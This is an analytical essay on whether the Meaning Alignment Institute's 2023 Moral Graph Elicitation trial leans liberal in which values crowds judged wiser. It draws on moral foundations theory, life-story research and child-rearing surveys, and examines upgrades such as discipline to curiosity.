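# Liberal–conservative asymmetries in which values crowds rate as wiser

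## How a crowd is asked which value is wiser, and what the moral foundations are

Moral Graph Elicitation is a method for choosing the values an AI system should follow when it answers people. A chatbot interviews members of the public about what matters to them, then asks them which of two values is wiser in a given situation. The main trial, in 2023, had 500 American participants. One topic was a parent whose ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework, and participants proposed values that included instilling discipline and igniting curiosity. Participants then judged whether a person who moves from discipline to curiosity has become wiser, and they broadly agreed that the person has.

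Psychologists report that liberals in the United States give less weight than conservatives to loyalty, authority and purity. Discipline seems closer to authority than curiosity does, so a crowd's verdict that curiosity is wiser than discipline could reflect one side's idea of moral maturity, even if both sides took part. But Americans of both parties may recognise the same growth in wisdom, and curiosity may really be the wiser value. A partisan tilt is a systematic lean of the accepted judgments toward values that one political side holds more strongly. Whether crowd judgments of wisdom have this tilt depends a good deal on how the crowd makes them.

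*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the method and reports the trial. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* is an earlier, less formal report on the same trial, which the institute ran under the name Democratic Fine-Tuning with funding from OpenAI. The trial produced an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training a model. The researchers left the training for later.

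Klingefjord and colleagues' method looks for a direction of improvement in people's values. They rejected two simpler designs, which were to let people vote for their favourite values or to look for the values that the widest range of people accept. They argue that values depend on context, so someone with a family of twelve in a small town may need different ones from a single person in a city. People's values also change as they learn, and averaging would discard that learning and select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". A partisan tilt, if there is one, would therefore be in what the method identifies as improvement.

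### From an opinion to a values card

Each participant first picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the abortion scenario, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the parenting scenario, which is about homework, a parent asks how to make a boy "behave properly". In the third, the user asks for a description of the weapons that rioters used when they stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The researchers chose these topics because they divide people. They asked participants what ChatGPT should consider when it responds, rather than asking them to write the response.

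People tended to reply with a rule, a goal or a slogan, and the interview was meant to find the value behind it. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, conducted the interview from written instructions. It usually started by asking what the person paid attention to when acting on the value they had in mind. If they replied with a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan protected. If they got stuck, it might ask for a story from their own life, or for somebody they admired and what that person would notice when choosing.

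The chatbot tries to elicit attentional policies, which are the criteria a person attends to when making a choice. Only some of these criteria count as part of a value. Someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open, and may also look for a place that allows the intimacy they want. The intimacy counts because the person cares about it for its own sake, whereas being open is merely useful. Klingefjord and colleagues take this distinction from the philosopher Charles Taylor, and they define a value as a set of non-instrumental criteria that people often use together in one kind of choice.

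An interview can produce a value quite different from the participant's opening position, as one transcript from the abortion scenario shows. The participant began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. When asked about a personal decision, the participant recalled being afraid during a pregnancy scare in college and not thinking about anyone else, then described turning to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot summarized this on a card titled "Religious Adherence". The card's list includes situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions, and feelings of loyalty and blessing from keeping to religious principles. Nothing on the card forbids abortion. The participant accepted it, but only for use with fellow Christians.

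The interview is meant to produce a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a list of what a person with this value attends to. About 97% of participants got as far as a card. The list is the most important part. In a talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord describes the title and summary as generated text that matters little, and uses honesty to show why something more exact is needed. One person, when being honest, watches for a bodily sense that they fully mean what they say. Another checks whether their words might suggest more than they intended, and a third asks how strong the evidence is. These become three separate cards, although all three people would say that they value honesty.

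The same format changes how political values look. In Klingefjord and colleagues' comparison for the abortion question, "Authority, Tradition" is the broad label for the value behind a right-wing position. The corresponding values card criterion is whether ChatGPT can help the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience. On the left, the broad label is "Freedom, Agency", and the criterion is whether ChatGPT can encourage the person to make their own choice without imposing an agenda. Both criteria came from real participants, and both are milder than the positions they replace. The change is arguably larger on the right, since seeking advice from an older person is much weaker than obeying a religious leader.

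Many participants describe nearly the same value, so the system merges duplicates in a pool of cards that starts empty. When an interview ends, software searches the pool for cards whose lists resemble the new one, and a language model decides whether any of them is the same value. The written criteria are strict. Someone following one list should pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other, and each card's author should feel that the other card fully captures what they care about. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them; otherwise, the new card joins the pool. In a later check, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well. Only cards from the pool go forward to the comparison of values.

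### What "wiser" means, and how people vote on it

Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B for some context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. The researchers name two main ways this can happen. A may clarify what was really important about B, an idea from Taylor, or it may balance B adequately against other important values, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For example, a value that shows when honesty should come before tact would be wiser than plain honesty in the second way. A move that people judge to have made someone wiser is a value upgrade.

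Many changes in what people care about are not value upgrades. In the parenting scenario, for example, participants saw no upgrade in either direction between fostering a healthy family environment and igniting curiosity. The researchers call a move between these two a shift in focus, because the person has decided that a different good matters. Moving from discipline to curiosity is an upgrade, on their account, because both serve a sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better.

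That account depends on why a parent wanted discipline. A parent might want it because it leads to achievement, and then curiosity could well replace it. Another might want it because a child should learn to meet an obligation that bores him, or to do as his parents ask. For that parent, curiosity clarifies nothing, and moving from discipline to curiosity is a shift in focus or simply a loss. The definition allows for this, since it depends on which value a particular person considers wiser and appeals to no universal rule that could overrule them. But the graph can have only one direction for everybody.

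The definition is hard to apply in the abstract, so participants judged transition stories. A transition story is a short first-person story, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another. The model first groups together cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For a pair from the same group it then works through a series of prompts:

- What were both values really about?
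- What became clear about the old value once the person saw this?
- How did each item on the old card change?

For discipline and curiosity in contexts where motivation is a problem, GPT-4 generated the explanation that both values are about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. In the finished story, the narrator used to think discipline was the key to success, stuck to routines and ended up exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator reads happily for hours without having to force it, and concludes that curiosity is the more enjoyable and sustainable route.

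The Meaning Alignment Institute describes the upgrade as one about parenting, and says there was broad agreement that igniting a child's curiosity is wiser than just disciplining the child. But the story voters read is about an adult's own motivation, and there is no parent or child in it. A conservative father could agree that the astronomer has learned something and still think his son should do his homework because he was told to. His yes vote would still count toward the upgrade.

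Participants read the story alongside the two values cards and answered whether the person in it had become wiser, not which value they preferred. The paper gives the possible answers as yes, no and not sure, but the institute's report lists four: an increase in wisdom, a decrease, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure. The difference matters a little because a voter who thinks discipline and curiosity are separate goods has an obvious answer only on the longer list.

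### The sample and the finished graph

The researchers recruited 500 participants through Prolific, an online service that supplies people for studies, and matched them to the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Each participant saw three transition stories, which the software chose because they were close to the participant's own value. The people who voted on a particular pair of values were therefore not a random sample of the 500, and their mix of parties may have differed from that of the whole group.

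When voters largely agreed on which of two values was wiser, the pair became an edge in the moral graph, a network of values cards. Each edge runs from the less wise value to the one judged wiser and carries the context in which the judgment holds, such as "When motivation is an issue". The trial's graph had 85 values and 100 edges. Five hundred people voting on three stories each could cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 per edge even if every vote went to a pair that became an edge. Splitting those votes by party leaves a handful from each party. Neither the paper nor the institute's report gives the count by party for each upgrade, so most of the evidence on partisan tilt is indirect.

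Klingefjord and colleagues identified the winning values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages by the links that point to them. If one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A, the vote for A also helps D. They compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals. The advantage is that a value few people hold can still win if the chains lead to it. However, a bias in the early links would also carry through to the values at the end of the chain.

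The institute reports that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on values for ChatGPT to use, even on abortion. Moral foundations theory gives the main reason to doubt that this agreement is neutral between them.

### The five moral foundations

In psychology, moral foundations theory holds that moral judgment draws on several sets of intuitions. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, compare these foundations to taste buds because each produces a quick feeling of liking or disliking when a person notices a certain pattern in social life. They argue that every culture has the same five foundations but that cultures differ in how much they build on each. The standard list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Paruzel-Czachura, Domurat and Nowak (2023), in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, used short scenes in which somebody violates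 one of the foundations, and the first four examples below come from that study.

- Care is sensitivity to the suffering of others, and it supports virtues such as kindness and compassion. A woman who remarks out loud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans offends against care.
- Fairness covers justice, rights and giving back what one has received. A boy offends against it when he skips to the front of a line because his friend works there.
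- Loyalty is attachment to one's own group, whether that is a family, a team or a country. An ambassador who jokes abroad about the stupidity of the people back home is being disloyal.
- Authority covers respect for rank and tradition, and also the duties that leaders owe to those below them. An employee offends against it by trying to undermine all of her boss's ideas in front of others.
- Purity is concern with keeping body and soul from degradation, and grows out of disgust. A parent who believes that chastity is still an important virtue for teenagers is drawing on purity, even where nobody would come to any harm.

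Older papers use double names for the moral foundations, such as harm/care and ingroup/loyalty. Some later versions add liberty as a sixth foundation or divide fairness into equality and proportionality, but most research on political differences uses the list of five.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, sort the five moral foundations into two groups, according to how a society keeps selfishness in check. The individualizing foundations, care and fairness, support protecting individuals directly and teaching people to respect each other's rights. The binding foundations, loyalty, authority and purity, support strengthening groups and institutions and tying people into roles and duties that restrain them. Graham and colleagues connect the binding foundations with moralities that stress loyalty, duty and self-control.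 Self-control is close to the topic of the discipline card, although the card's text covers role models, strategies and a sense of achievement and does not include obedience.

A foundation is much broader than a value on a card. Graham and colleagues describe foundations as psychological systems that make some moral lessons easier to learn than others, not as values or virtues, and a single card could draw on two or three of them. Klingefjord and colleagues think the broad motives that moral psychologists study, including purity, are too vague to guide a model, and they did not sort their 85 cards by foundation. Anyone who calls an upgrade a move away from the binding foundations is therefore interpreting the cards. This is easy for "Religious Adherence", which includes feelings of loyalty, but harder for discipline. Graham and colleagues asked participants about the statement "Respect for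 authority is something all children need to learn", and a parent who agrees with it may have had more in mind than motivation when asking for a well-behaved son.

Moral foundations theory describes what people treat as moral. It does not rank the foundations, so it cannot show by itself whether a move away from authority is a mistake or progress.

### Liberals and conservatives, Democrats and Republicans

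Graham and colleagues claim that liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five foundations.

"Liberal" here has its American sense of left of centre. Graham and colleagues asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, with moderate in the middle. The Moral Graph Elicitation trial used political affiliation, and the institute compares Republicans with Democrats. Most American liberals side with the Democrats and most conservatives with the Republicans, so findings about ideology are a fair guide to the parties. But both parties also include moderates, so the gap between people who call themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative will normally be wider than the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican.

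Graham and colleagues expect the division between the two groups of foundations to explain much of the difference between left and right, especially in the United States. They also point out exceptions. Socialist and communist movements have put the group above the individual, and libertarians, who usually count as part of the right, prize individual freedom.

Most of the evidence is American, with exceptions such as Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues' survey of 479 women in Poland. The trial took place only in the United States. Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well their process would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

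## The view that the parties agree once slogans are set aside

If Republicans and Democrats share most of their values despite their political differences, a crowd drawn from both parties has little partisan tilt to pass on. The Meaning Alignment Institute holds a version of this view and hopes to train a single model that people in both parties, and eventually in other cultures, would consider wise. Its *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a plan from August 2023, two months before the trial's results, describes the alternative as an arms race in which each party would tune models to rile up its own voters and wear down the other side's.

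The institute expects the parties to keep disagreeing about abortion and about exactly what ChatGPT should write, but to agree much more about what ChatGPT should take into account. It reasons that the values beneath people's slogans are more widely shared than the slogans, and that people who still hold different values can often agree on a third value that is wiser than either.

### What lies beneath a slogan

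The institute calls rules and slogans "ideological commitments". A participant who says that the pregnant girl should talk to her local religious leader is stating a rule, and the reason for it may be that she ought to have wise people in her life to advise her. The reason for the slogan "Her body, her choice" may be that people have to live with the decisions they make, and neither reason is specific to one party.

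Klingefjord and colleagues count a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. A value can lead someone to such a position. For example, a person might oppose hierarchies because they want to hear out people with little power, or because they think large hierarchies are inefficient. Peer pressure or the wish to share a cause with others can also lead there. Two people may therefore care about similar things even if their slogans are opposed, and sharing a slogan does not guarantee that they do.

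The institute applies this even to repugnant positions. It planned for the chatbot to interview someone who expressed white supremacist views until the chatbot found a motive others could relate to, such as protecting one's community, and the person agreed that this motive captured what they cared about.

The institute also thinks that ordinary surveys exaggerate disagreement. Researchers for the World Values Survey ask 60,000 people around the world whether they agree, for example, that we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but they don't ask what faith or science makes possible in those people's lives. The institute suggests that if they did, they might find much more agreement. This is a conjecture, since the institute did not interview those respondents, and it says only that disagreement about values is "at least partly" an illusion.

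Set out in full, Klingefjord and colleagues' comparison for the abortion question runs from the policies each side prefers to criteria for ChatGPT:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Leftist abortion policies | Rightist abortion policies |
| Rule | "Pro-choice" | "Follow the word of the religious leader" |
| Broad value | Freedom, agency | Authority, tradition |
| Criteria for ChatGPT | Encourage the person to choose for herself, with no other agenda; find actions that affirm her autonomy | Help her find people with more wisdom and life experience; help her see her life through the eyes of someone older |

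The two rules are in tension, but ChatGPT could satisfy all four criteria in one reply by suggesting that the girl talk to her grandmother and making clear that the decision is the girl's own. This helps anyone who has to write one reply for everybody. But two people can accept the same reply and still disagree about which part of it matters more. The moral graph has to rank values, so the compatibility of the criteria doesn't settle whether its ranking favors liberal or conservative values.

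The institute concedes in a note to its report that a rule does not always have an underlying value. When it has none, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. Agreement about that other thing is little evidence that people agree on the original dispute. For example, someone may oppose abortion simply because they believe it kills a child, and it is hard to see what more widely shared value they would be expressing.

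### Four ways of avoiding conflict

Klingefjord and colleagues say they could build a coherent graph on topics like abortion because their process avoids conflicts between values in four ways.

- One side of the apparent conflict may be a slogan, and the value that led the person to it may be compatible with the other side's. They call this the main way.
- Two values may apply in different contexts. What matters when a user is in distress may differ from what matters when the user has a decision to make.
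- People who hold different values may find a balancing value that both judge wiser. It may show how to honour both at once, or it may get closer to the root of the matter.
- If none of this works, the researchers leave the disagreement out of the graph and make no recommendation between the two values. They did this about 4% of the time.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Full-Stack Alignment* that respect for the person one is talking to may be the value that balances honesty and tact.

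Only the balancing value requires people to change their minds about a real conflict. Sorting out slogans and contexts shows that people disagreed less than it seemed, and leaving a pair out postpones the conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues give a figure only for the omissions, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from people changing their minds.

The institute also designed the method for problems in which a group searches for an outcome that is good for everyone, which its August 2023 plan distinguishes from contests over who should win and who should lose. The institute meant the interview to filter out collective goals, and it asked which values are "wise" partly to discourage people from choosing whatever serves their own group. It expected contests over power to show up in the graph as loops, with each group's votes pointing its own way, and recommended a different procedure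 for them.

Much of the party conflict over abortion is about what the law should permit. The researchers left that out of the trial and asked how a chatbot should talk to one frightened girl. That question is more relevant to designing a chatbot, and partisans may well agree more about it. But their agreement was partly a result of what the researchers asked.

### Third values and disputed edges

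The most direct evidence of agreement between the parties comes from a search of the trial's data. The institute reports that Republicans and Democrats produced slightly different values in their interviews. It then looked for cases in which a Republican voted for value A, a Democrat voted for value B, and each judged a third value, C, wiser than the one they had voted for. It reports many such cases and marked these third values in blue on its map of the graph.

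The convergence view predicts this pattern, but the search needed only one Republican and one Democrat to count a case. If five Republicans who had voted for A each had a 30% chance of accepting the move from A to C, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 83%. The institute's report doesn't include the number of cases found, or how often a member of one party accepted a third value that a member of the other rejected. Without that comparison, the cases don't show that the parties agree, because many meetings in the middle could occur even if the parties leaned different ways.

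The two voters also answer different questions, since the Republican compares C with A and the Democrat compares C with B. Neither has to judge the other's starting value, so the institute's summary that both sides agree C is wiser than either A or B claims slightly more than their answers show.

The search also doesn't measure how far each person moved. A Republican might go from discipline to curiosity, while a Democrat arrives at curiosity from a value already close to it. They would end in the same place, but the Republican would have given up more. One sequence in the institute's report raises this possibility. Participants agreed that instead of listing viewpoints in bullet points, ChatGPT would do better to help people find human mentors or explore the options with them. They thought it better still to help people think critically about the viewpoints and apply their own critiques.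 Finding mentors is close to the criterion that Klingefjord and colleagues derived from authority and tradition, and here it is a step toward thinking for oneself. Both parties may have sincerely endorsed that order, even though it suits one side better.

The institute's second piece of evidence is how seldom voters disagreed about direction. Of 71 possible edges with enough votes to consider, it dropped only 2 because people disputed which value was wiser. (The later paper has more edges and a slightly higher rate of omission, so the two counts probably come from different versions of the analysis.)

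This is good evidence against outright opposition between the parties. If Republicans had generally seen growth where Democrats saw decline, the votes in a politically representative sample would have split on far more than 2 pairs. It is weaker evidence against a milder difference, because a pair can pass even if a smaller majority of Republicans than Democrats accepts the upgrade. GPT-4 also chose which values to pair, so the 71 pairs were not a random selection of moral disagreements and may have left out those on which the parties differ most fundamentally.

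### How Republicans and Democrats felt about it

In a survey after the trial, large majorities said that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, Republicans more strongly than Democrats. Republicans were also more likely to say that the process had clarified what mattered to them, as 71% of all participants did. Members of both parties, especially Republicans, said they would trust the process to create a wise version of ChatGPT, and both thought their own contributions would probably make a difference to it. The institute describes these party differences only in words and doesn't give percentages for each party.

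Democrats scored higher on one question, whether seeing other people's values had increased their respect for those people. About 75% of participants said it had. The question was about other participants in general, although the institute's summary describes the result as respect for people across the political divide. Someone who admired a card about curiosity wouldn't necessarily have known or guessed how its author voted.

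These results count against one version of the worry about tilt. If the interview had obviously watered down conservative values, Republicans should have been less satisfied, but they were the more satisfied group. Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether people who began with slogans felt less well represented. They had a language model score each participant's opening answer from 1 to 5 for ideology, and the score did not correlate with how well people later felt the process had represented them.

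The scoring instructions were rather broad, though. An answer counted as ideological if it repeated talking points, tried to persuade the reader, or passed strong judgment on how other people live. A considered belief that abortion is wrong could score high on that last point without being a slogan.

People can also feel represented without agreeing about which values are wiser. A father can say that the discipline card describes him perfectly and still reject the move to curiosity. The survey question mentioned the values people had voted for as well as those they had submitted, so a yes covers more than the person's own card. But someone who turned down all three of the upgrades they saw could also answer yes. Republicans' stronger endorsement is therefore better evidence about the interviews than about the graph.

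People may also have liked the cards because they were general. In an extra step, participants saw values from their own scenario mixed with values from the other two, and chose the ones they thought would be wise to apply. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values will carry over to new situations. They may be right, but a value that suits a question about homework as well as one about abortion may not address what divides people on abortion. The test may also overstate how general the cards are, because the software favoured cards that resembled the participant's own.

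The researchers ran two comparison studies, each with 300 Americans, to see whether another method would have pleased people as much. Both used Pol.is, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and one used the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy, which is whether people recognise and endorse the values that shape a model. Politeness to the researchers is therefore a less likely explanation for its high scores, since the Pol.is participants had the same reason to be polite. The comparison doesn't show whether the advantage was equally large in both parties.

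### What the 89% agreed to

The trial's best-known result is that 89% of participants thought the moral graph was fair. If most people accept the graph even when their own value loses, the losing side doesn't seem to feel cheated, whichever side it is. How much more we can conclude from the figure depends on what participants were asked, which Klingefjord and colleagues describe in two ways.

The paper's main text reports that participants each saw their own value and two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. They were then asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed. An appendix on ideology instead reports that people who had submitted a less wise value were asked whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. The appendix cites the main text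 for this number, so it appears to be the same result.

The two descriptions differ on the point that matters for partisan tilt. People who endorse the winning value over their own have changed at least their ranking, whereas people who call a position fair may only have accepted the outcome, as voters do when they lose an honest election. They might also be pleased that their value beat the one below it. The description in the main text is more detailed and is probably the better guide to what participants saw. On that reading, the 89% is evidence of acceptance, and an unknown share of it is also evidence of agreement.

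Edelman and colleagues later described the result differently, saying that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair. Three of them, Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord, wrote the original paper, so the difference more likely comes from loose summarizing than from new information.

None of these accounts breaks the 89% down by party, so there could still be a sizeable gap between the parties. About 55 of the 500 people did not agree. Suppose a third of the sample were Republicans and all 55 were among them. Then only about two thirds of Republicans would have called their position fair, while everyone else did. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the Republicans' greater trust in the process makes it unlikely.

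The institute acknowledges that participants judged a process and a map of values, and that none of them had used a model trained on the graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. A conservative parent might accept a graph that ranks curiosity above discipline, but feel differently when ChatGPT keeps suggesting astronomy to a boy who hasn't done his homework.

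### What has followed since 2023

The trial was one of ten projects in an OpenAI programme on public input into AI. Each team received $100,000, and nearly 1,000 had applied (*Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). VentureBeat reported that the teams found it hard to reach agreement among polarized groups, a less encouraging result than the institute's own. The institute's interviews and stories may work better than other methods, or they may make disagreement harder to see.

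A larger trial would help, and the institute planned one in October 2023, with participants from around the world and 100 scenarios instead of 3. It estimated that recruiting people and running the software would cost $50,000. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues said they were already training a model on a new, larger graph.

Later work relied on text written by language models instead of a larger crowd. The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of research projects describes the larger graph as "synthetic". In *Wise AI*, a funding request, Klingefjord proposed generating artificial data from the same theories of moral learning and paying workers to evaluate the resulting model. In 2024, the institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model trained on artificial conversations in which a language model worked out what would be wise to attend to. Because no crowd chose those values,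 the model can't show whether Republicans and Democrats would both accept one trained on values they had chosen.

*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the argument from AI systems to companies, markets and governments. It repeats the case against slogans, adding that "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values" can signal group membership or stand for complex views about safety and the welfare of children. Its evidence on the method is again the 2023 trial, with no breakdown by party, and it lists as an open question whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations. The Meaning Alignment Institute's posts up to February 2026 do not announce a larger graph made by a crowd, or one made outside the United States. The most recent post, *Model Integrity and Character*, is about whether an AI model can have a stable character. The institute has also proposed a moral graph for the dispute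 over housing policy in San Francisco, which would be a harder test because the participants would have to live with the result.

The existing data might be enough for a better test. The institute released data on its participants and their contributions with the 2023 report, and its search for third values must have used each voter's party. Someone with the same records could count how Republicans and Democrats voted on every upgrade, including the ones where they disagreed.

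## The view that the upgrades follow a liberal picture of maturity

The moral graph could lean liberal even if Republicans and Democrats agreed about every upgrade in it. This would happen if most of the changes that participants judged were ones that liberals think of as growing up. On this view, liberals expect a maturing person to become more open and empathetic and to rely more on their own judgment, while conservatives expect that person to gain self-control, take on duties and learn whom to listen to. Three of the upgrades published from the 2023 trial fit the liberal picture better.

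The evidence for two pictures of maturity comes from life-story interviews, personality research and surveys about raising children. None of this research involved the trial's 500 participants, so it can't show which picture they had in mind when they voted.

### The lessons people draw from their lives

*Family metaphors and moral intuitions* (2008), by the psychologist Dan McAdams and colleagues, examines how conservatives and liberals tell their life stories. The researchers interviewed 128 highly religious, politically active adults and analysed 12 key scenes in the stories, looking at how authority figures behaved and what lessons people took away. Conservatives tended to describe learning self-discipline, while liberals more often described learning empathy and openness.

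Everyone in the study was highly religious, so this can't simply be a difference between believers and nonbelievers. But politically active people probably hold firmer views than the average Republican or Democrat, so the gap may well be smaller in a sample like the trial's.

The study was partly a test of a theory by the linguist George Lakoff, who argues that people understand the nation as a family. In his account, conservatives imagine the government as a strict father who sets rules to protect his children, while liberals imagine it as a nurturant parent who gives children what they need to grow. If these models are deeply held, they should also affect how people remember the parents, teachers and pastors in their own lives.

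Only half of that prediction held. Conservatives did tend to portray authority figures as strict enforcers of moral rules, but liberals were no more likely than conservatives to describe nurturant ones. (McAdams's 2015 book, *The Art and Science of Personality Development*, says that liberals recalled more nurturance, which doesn't fit the original result.) An upgrade toward warmth or support in the moral graph would therefore be poor evidence of a liberal tilt, since conservatives' stories contain kind authority figures too. An upgrade from self-discipline toward openness would be better evidence, because the two groups did differ on those lessons.

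McAdams and colleagues also analysed people's long accounts of how their faith and morality had developed, which is close to what the trial asked about. Conservatives emphasised respect for hierarchy, allegiance to their groups and the purity of the self, while liberals gave more weight to harm and fairness. Graham and colleagues found the same pattern in questionnaires.

In *Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self*, McAdams uses George W. Bush as his example of a conservative life story. According to McAdams, Bush struggled through his twenties and thirties to find a story that gave his life a purpose. Around his fortieth birthday he settled into lasting commitments, went through a religious transformation and gave up alcohol. In the story Bush came to tell, he atones and recovers through self-discipline, and returns to the goodness and sobriety of his boyhood in Midland, Texas. This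 is almost the reverse of the trial's story about discipline, in which the narrator gives up routines and is happier for it.

One president is weak evidence, and McAdams admits that he has spent his career finding coherence in people's stories and tends to gloss over the contradictions. A more important limit is that the interviews show only what people learned from their own lives. A conservative whose main lesson was self-discipline might still recognise wisdom in somebody who learned to be curious.

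### Curiosity as a political trait

Two of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality are openness to experience, which includes intellectual curiosity, creativity and an interest in change, and conscientiousness, which includes being organised, dependable and self-disciplined. In its review of earlier research, *Twitter Language Use Reflects Psychological Differences between Democrats and Republicans* describes openness as the most consistent predictor of ideology, with liberals scoring considerably higher. Conscientiousness is the next most consistent, with conservatives scoring higher.

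The trial's best-known upgrade, from discipline to curiosity, goes from a trait on which conservatives score higher to one on which liberals score higher. Few other pairs of virtues would separate the two sides better by temperament.

McAdams connects these traits with two institutions that Americans trust to form young adults. The military exemplifies an ethic of loyalty and duty, which fits people who are low in openness. People who are high in openness are more comfortable with self-exploration and the pursuit of new knowledge, which he associates with the university and its ideal of critical thinking. He contrasts West Point with Berkeley. He also cautions that conservatives don't reject the modern world and that liberals do care about institutions such as the family. Still, a West Point cadet and a Berkeley undergraduate both expect to be more mature when they graduate, but they mean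 rather different things by maturity.

### What children should learn

In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, people choose which of two qualities is more important for a child to have. One question pairs curiosity with good manners, and another pairs obedience with self-reliance. Researchers use the answers to measure what they call authoritarianism, a misleading name because the questions have nothing to do with dictators. In the Niskanen Center's *How authoritarian parenting attitudes explain our political divides*, the political psychologist Christopher Federico describes the trait as a preference for conformity and obedience in groups over individual autonomy.

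In May 2026, the Pell Center (2026) asked 2,034 registered voters eight questions of this kind. The pairs included disciplined or adaptable, loyal or open-minded, and independence or respect for others. They closely resemble the choices in the moral graph, and they show that survey researchers associate discipline and open-mindedness with different outlooks.

Preferring obedience is common. In *One Leader Under God*, a 2024 report by PRRI, a polling organisation that studies religion and politics, 41% of Americans scored high on the child-rearing scale. PRRI also used a general scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which descends from research on fascism after the Second World War. On that scale, 43% of Americans and two-thirds of Republicans scored high. For 2025, PRRI gives the Republican share as 56% in *Inside the Authoritarian-Christian Nationalism Link*, but describes it as two-thirds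 in the same sentence.

These party figures are about authority in general, not parenting. PRRI describes the child-rearing scale as less tied to conservatism than the general one, so the parties are probably closer together on how to raise children. Both parties presumably include many people who want a well-mannered child and many who want a curious one. If the trial's parenting upgrades lean against obedience, they therefore go against the views of some Democrats as well.

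The surveys also make respondents choose between two good things. A mother who picks good manners over curiosity may want both, and she hasn't said that a parent who moves from valuing manners to valuing curiosity has become less wise. This may explain how people could broadly agree that curiosity is wiser than discipline in a country where four in ten score high on the child-rearing scale.

### From discipline to curiosity

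Klingefjord and colleagues justified this upgrade as a better route to achievement, but only the discipline card mentions achievement. The curiosity card lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user toward their passions.

Nothing on that list would lead ChatGPT to check whether the user had finished anything. A model that followed the winning card exactly would promote achievement only if achievement came with interest.

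The Meaning Alignment Institute describes the person in the story as realising that curiosity "covers everything they need". A conservative could reasonably reply that the boy in the parenting scenario already has interests, since he spends all his time at his computer, but hasn't learned to do something dull because he ought to. It would be nice if his homework fascinated him, but he will need discipline on the evenings when it doesn't, and later for tax returns and night feeds. On this view, adults differ from children largely in being able to act without feeling like it, so someone who gives up discipline because curiosity is more enjoyable has become less mature.

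Some research supports treating discipline as an achievement of maturity. McAdams reports that average conscientiousness and agreeableness rise gradually from young adulthood through late midlife. He doesn't list openness among the traits that rise. Ageing is different from becoming wiser, and he finds little evidence that people's values reliably improve as they get older. But adults typically change in the direction that conservatives describe.

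Conservatives may also know more about discipline from practice. *The self-control consequences of political ideology* reports three studies linking conservatism to better control of attention and more persistence at tasks, apparently because conservatives believe more strongly in free will. The relationship reversed when people saw free will as an obstacle to self-control.

Research on parents supports a compromise. Authoritative parenting combines love with clear standards, and McAdams reports that in most middle-class samples the children of such parents do well in many ways, including in empathy and conscience. People who rescued Jews during the Holocaust tended to remember their parents as loving disciplinarians who explained the reasons for their rules. A card that combined warmth with high standards might therefore have been wiser than either discipline or curiosity. Klingefjord and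 colleagues' method allows for such balancing values, but their published example uses curiosity instead.

### From religious adherence to personal growth

The researchers' language model rated the opening answer in the "Religious Adherence" interview as the most ideological response to the abortion question. The participant was already a Christian during a pregnancy scare in college, but would have had an abortion then because they were "more concerned about [themselves]".

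The chatbot asked what stood out now. The participant replied that they had "matured in my faith" and stopped being pro-choice. They had since learned to think of how others would feel and to consult the Bible.

In this story, growing wiser leads from a choice made for oneself to obedience to scripture. The story has much in common with the conservative life stories, although learning to consider other people's feelings is closer to the lessons in empathy that McAdams and colleagues heard more often from liberals. Hardly any of this is in the card. Its instruction to ChatGPT is to help users adhere to "their religious beliefs", with no mention of selfishness, other people's feelings or changing one's mind.

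The card's wording also covers every religion. The participant agreed that it was right for Christians but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep their faith would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to the participant and that ChatGPT wouldn't use it with everyone. The participant was still not satisfied, because they could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then asked them to consider only their own conversations with ChatGPT, and they accepted the card for use "only with fellow Christians".

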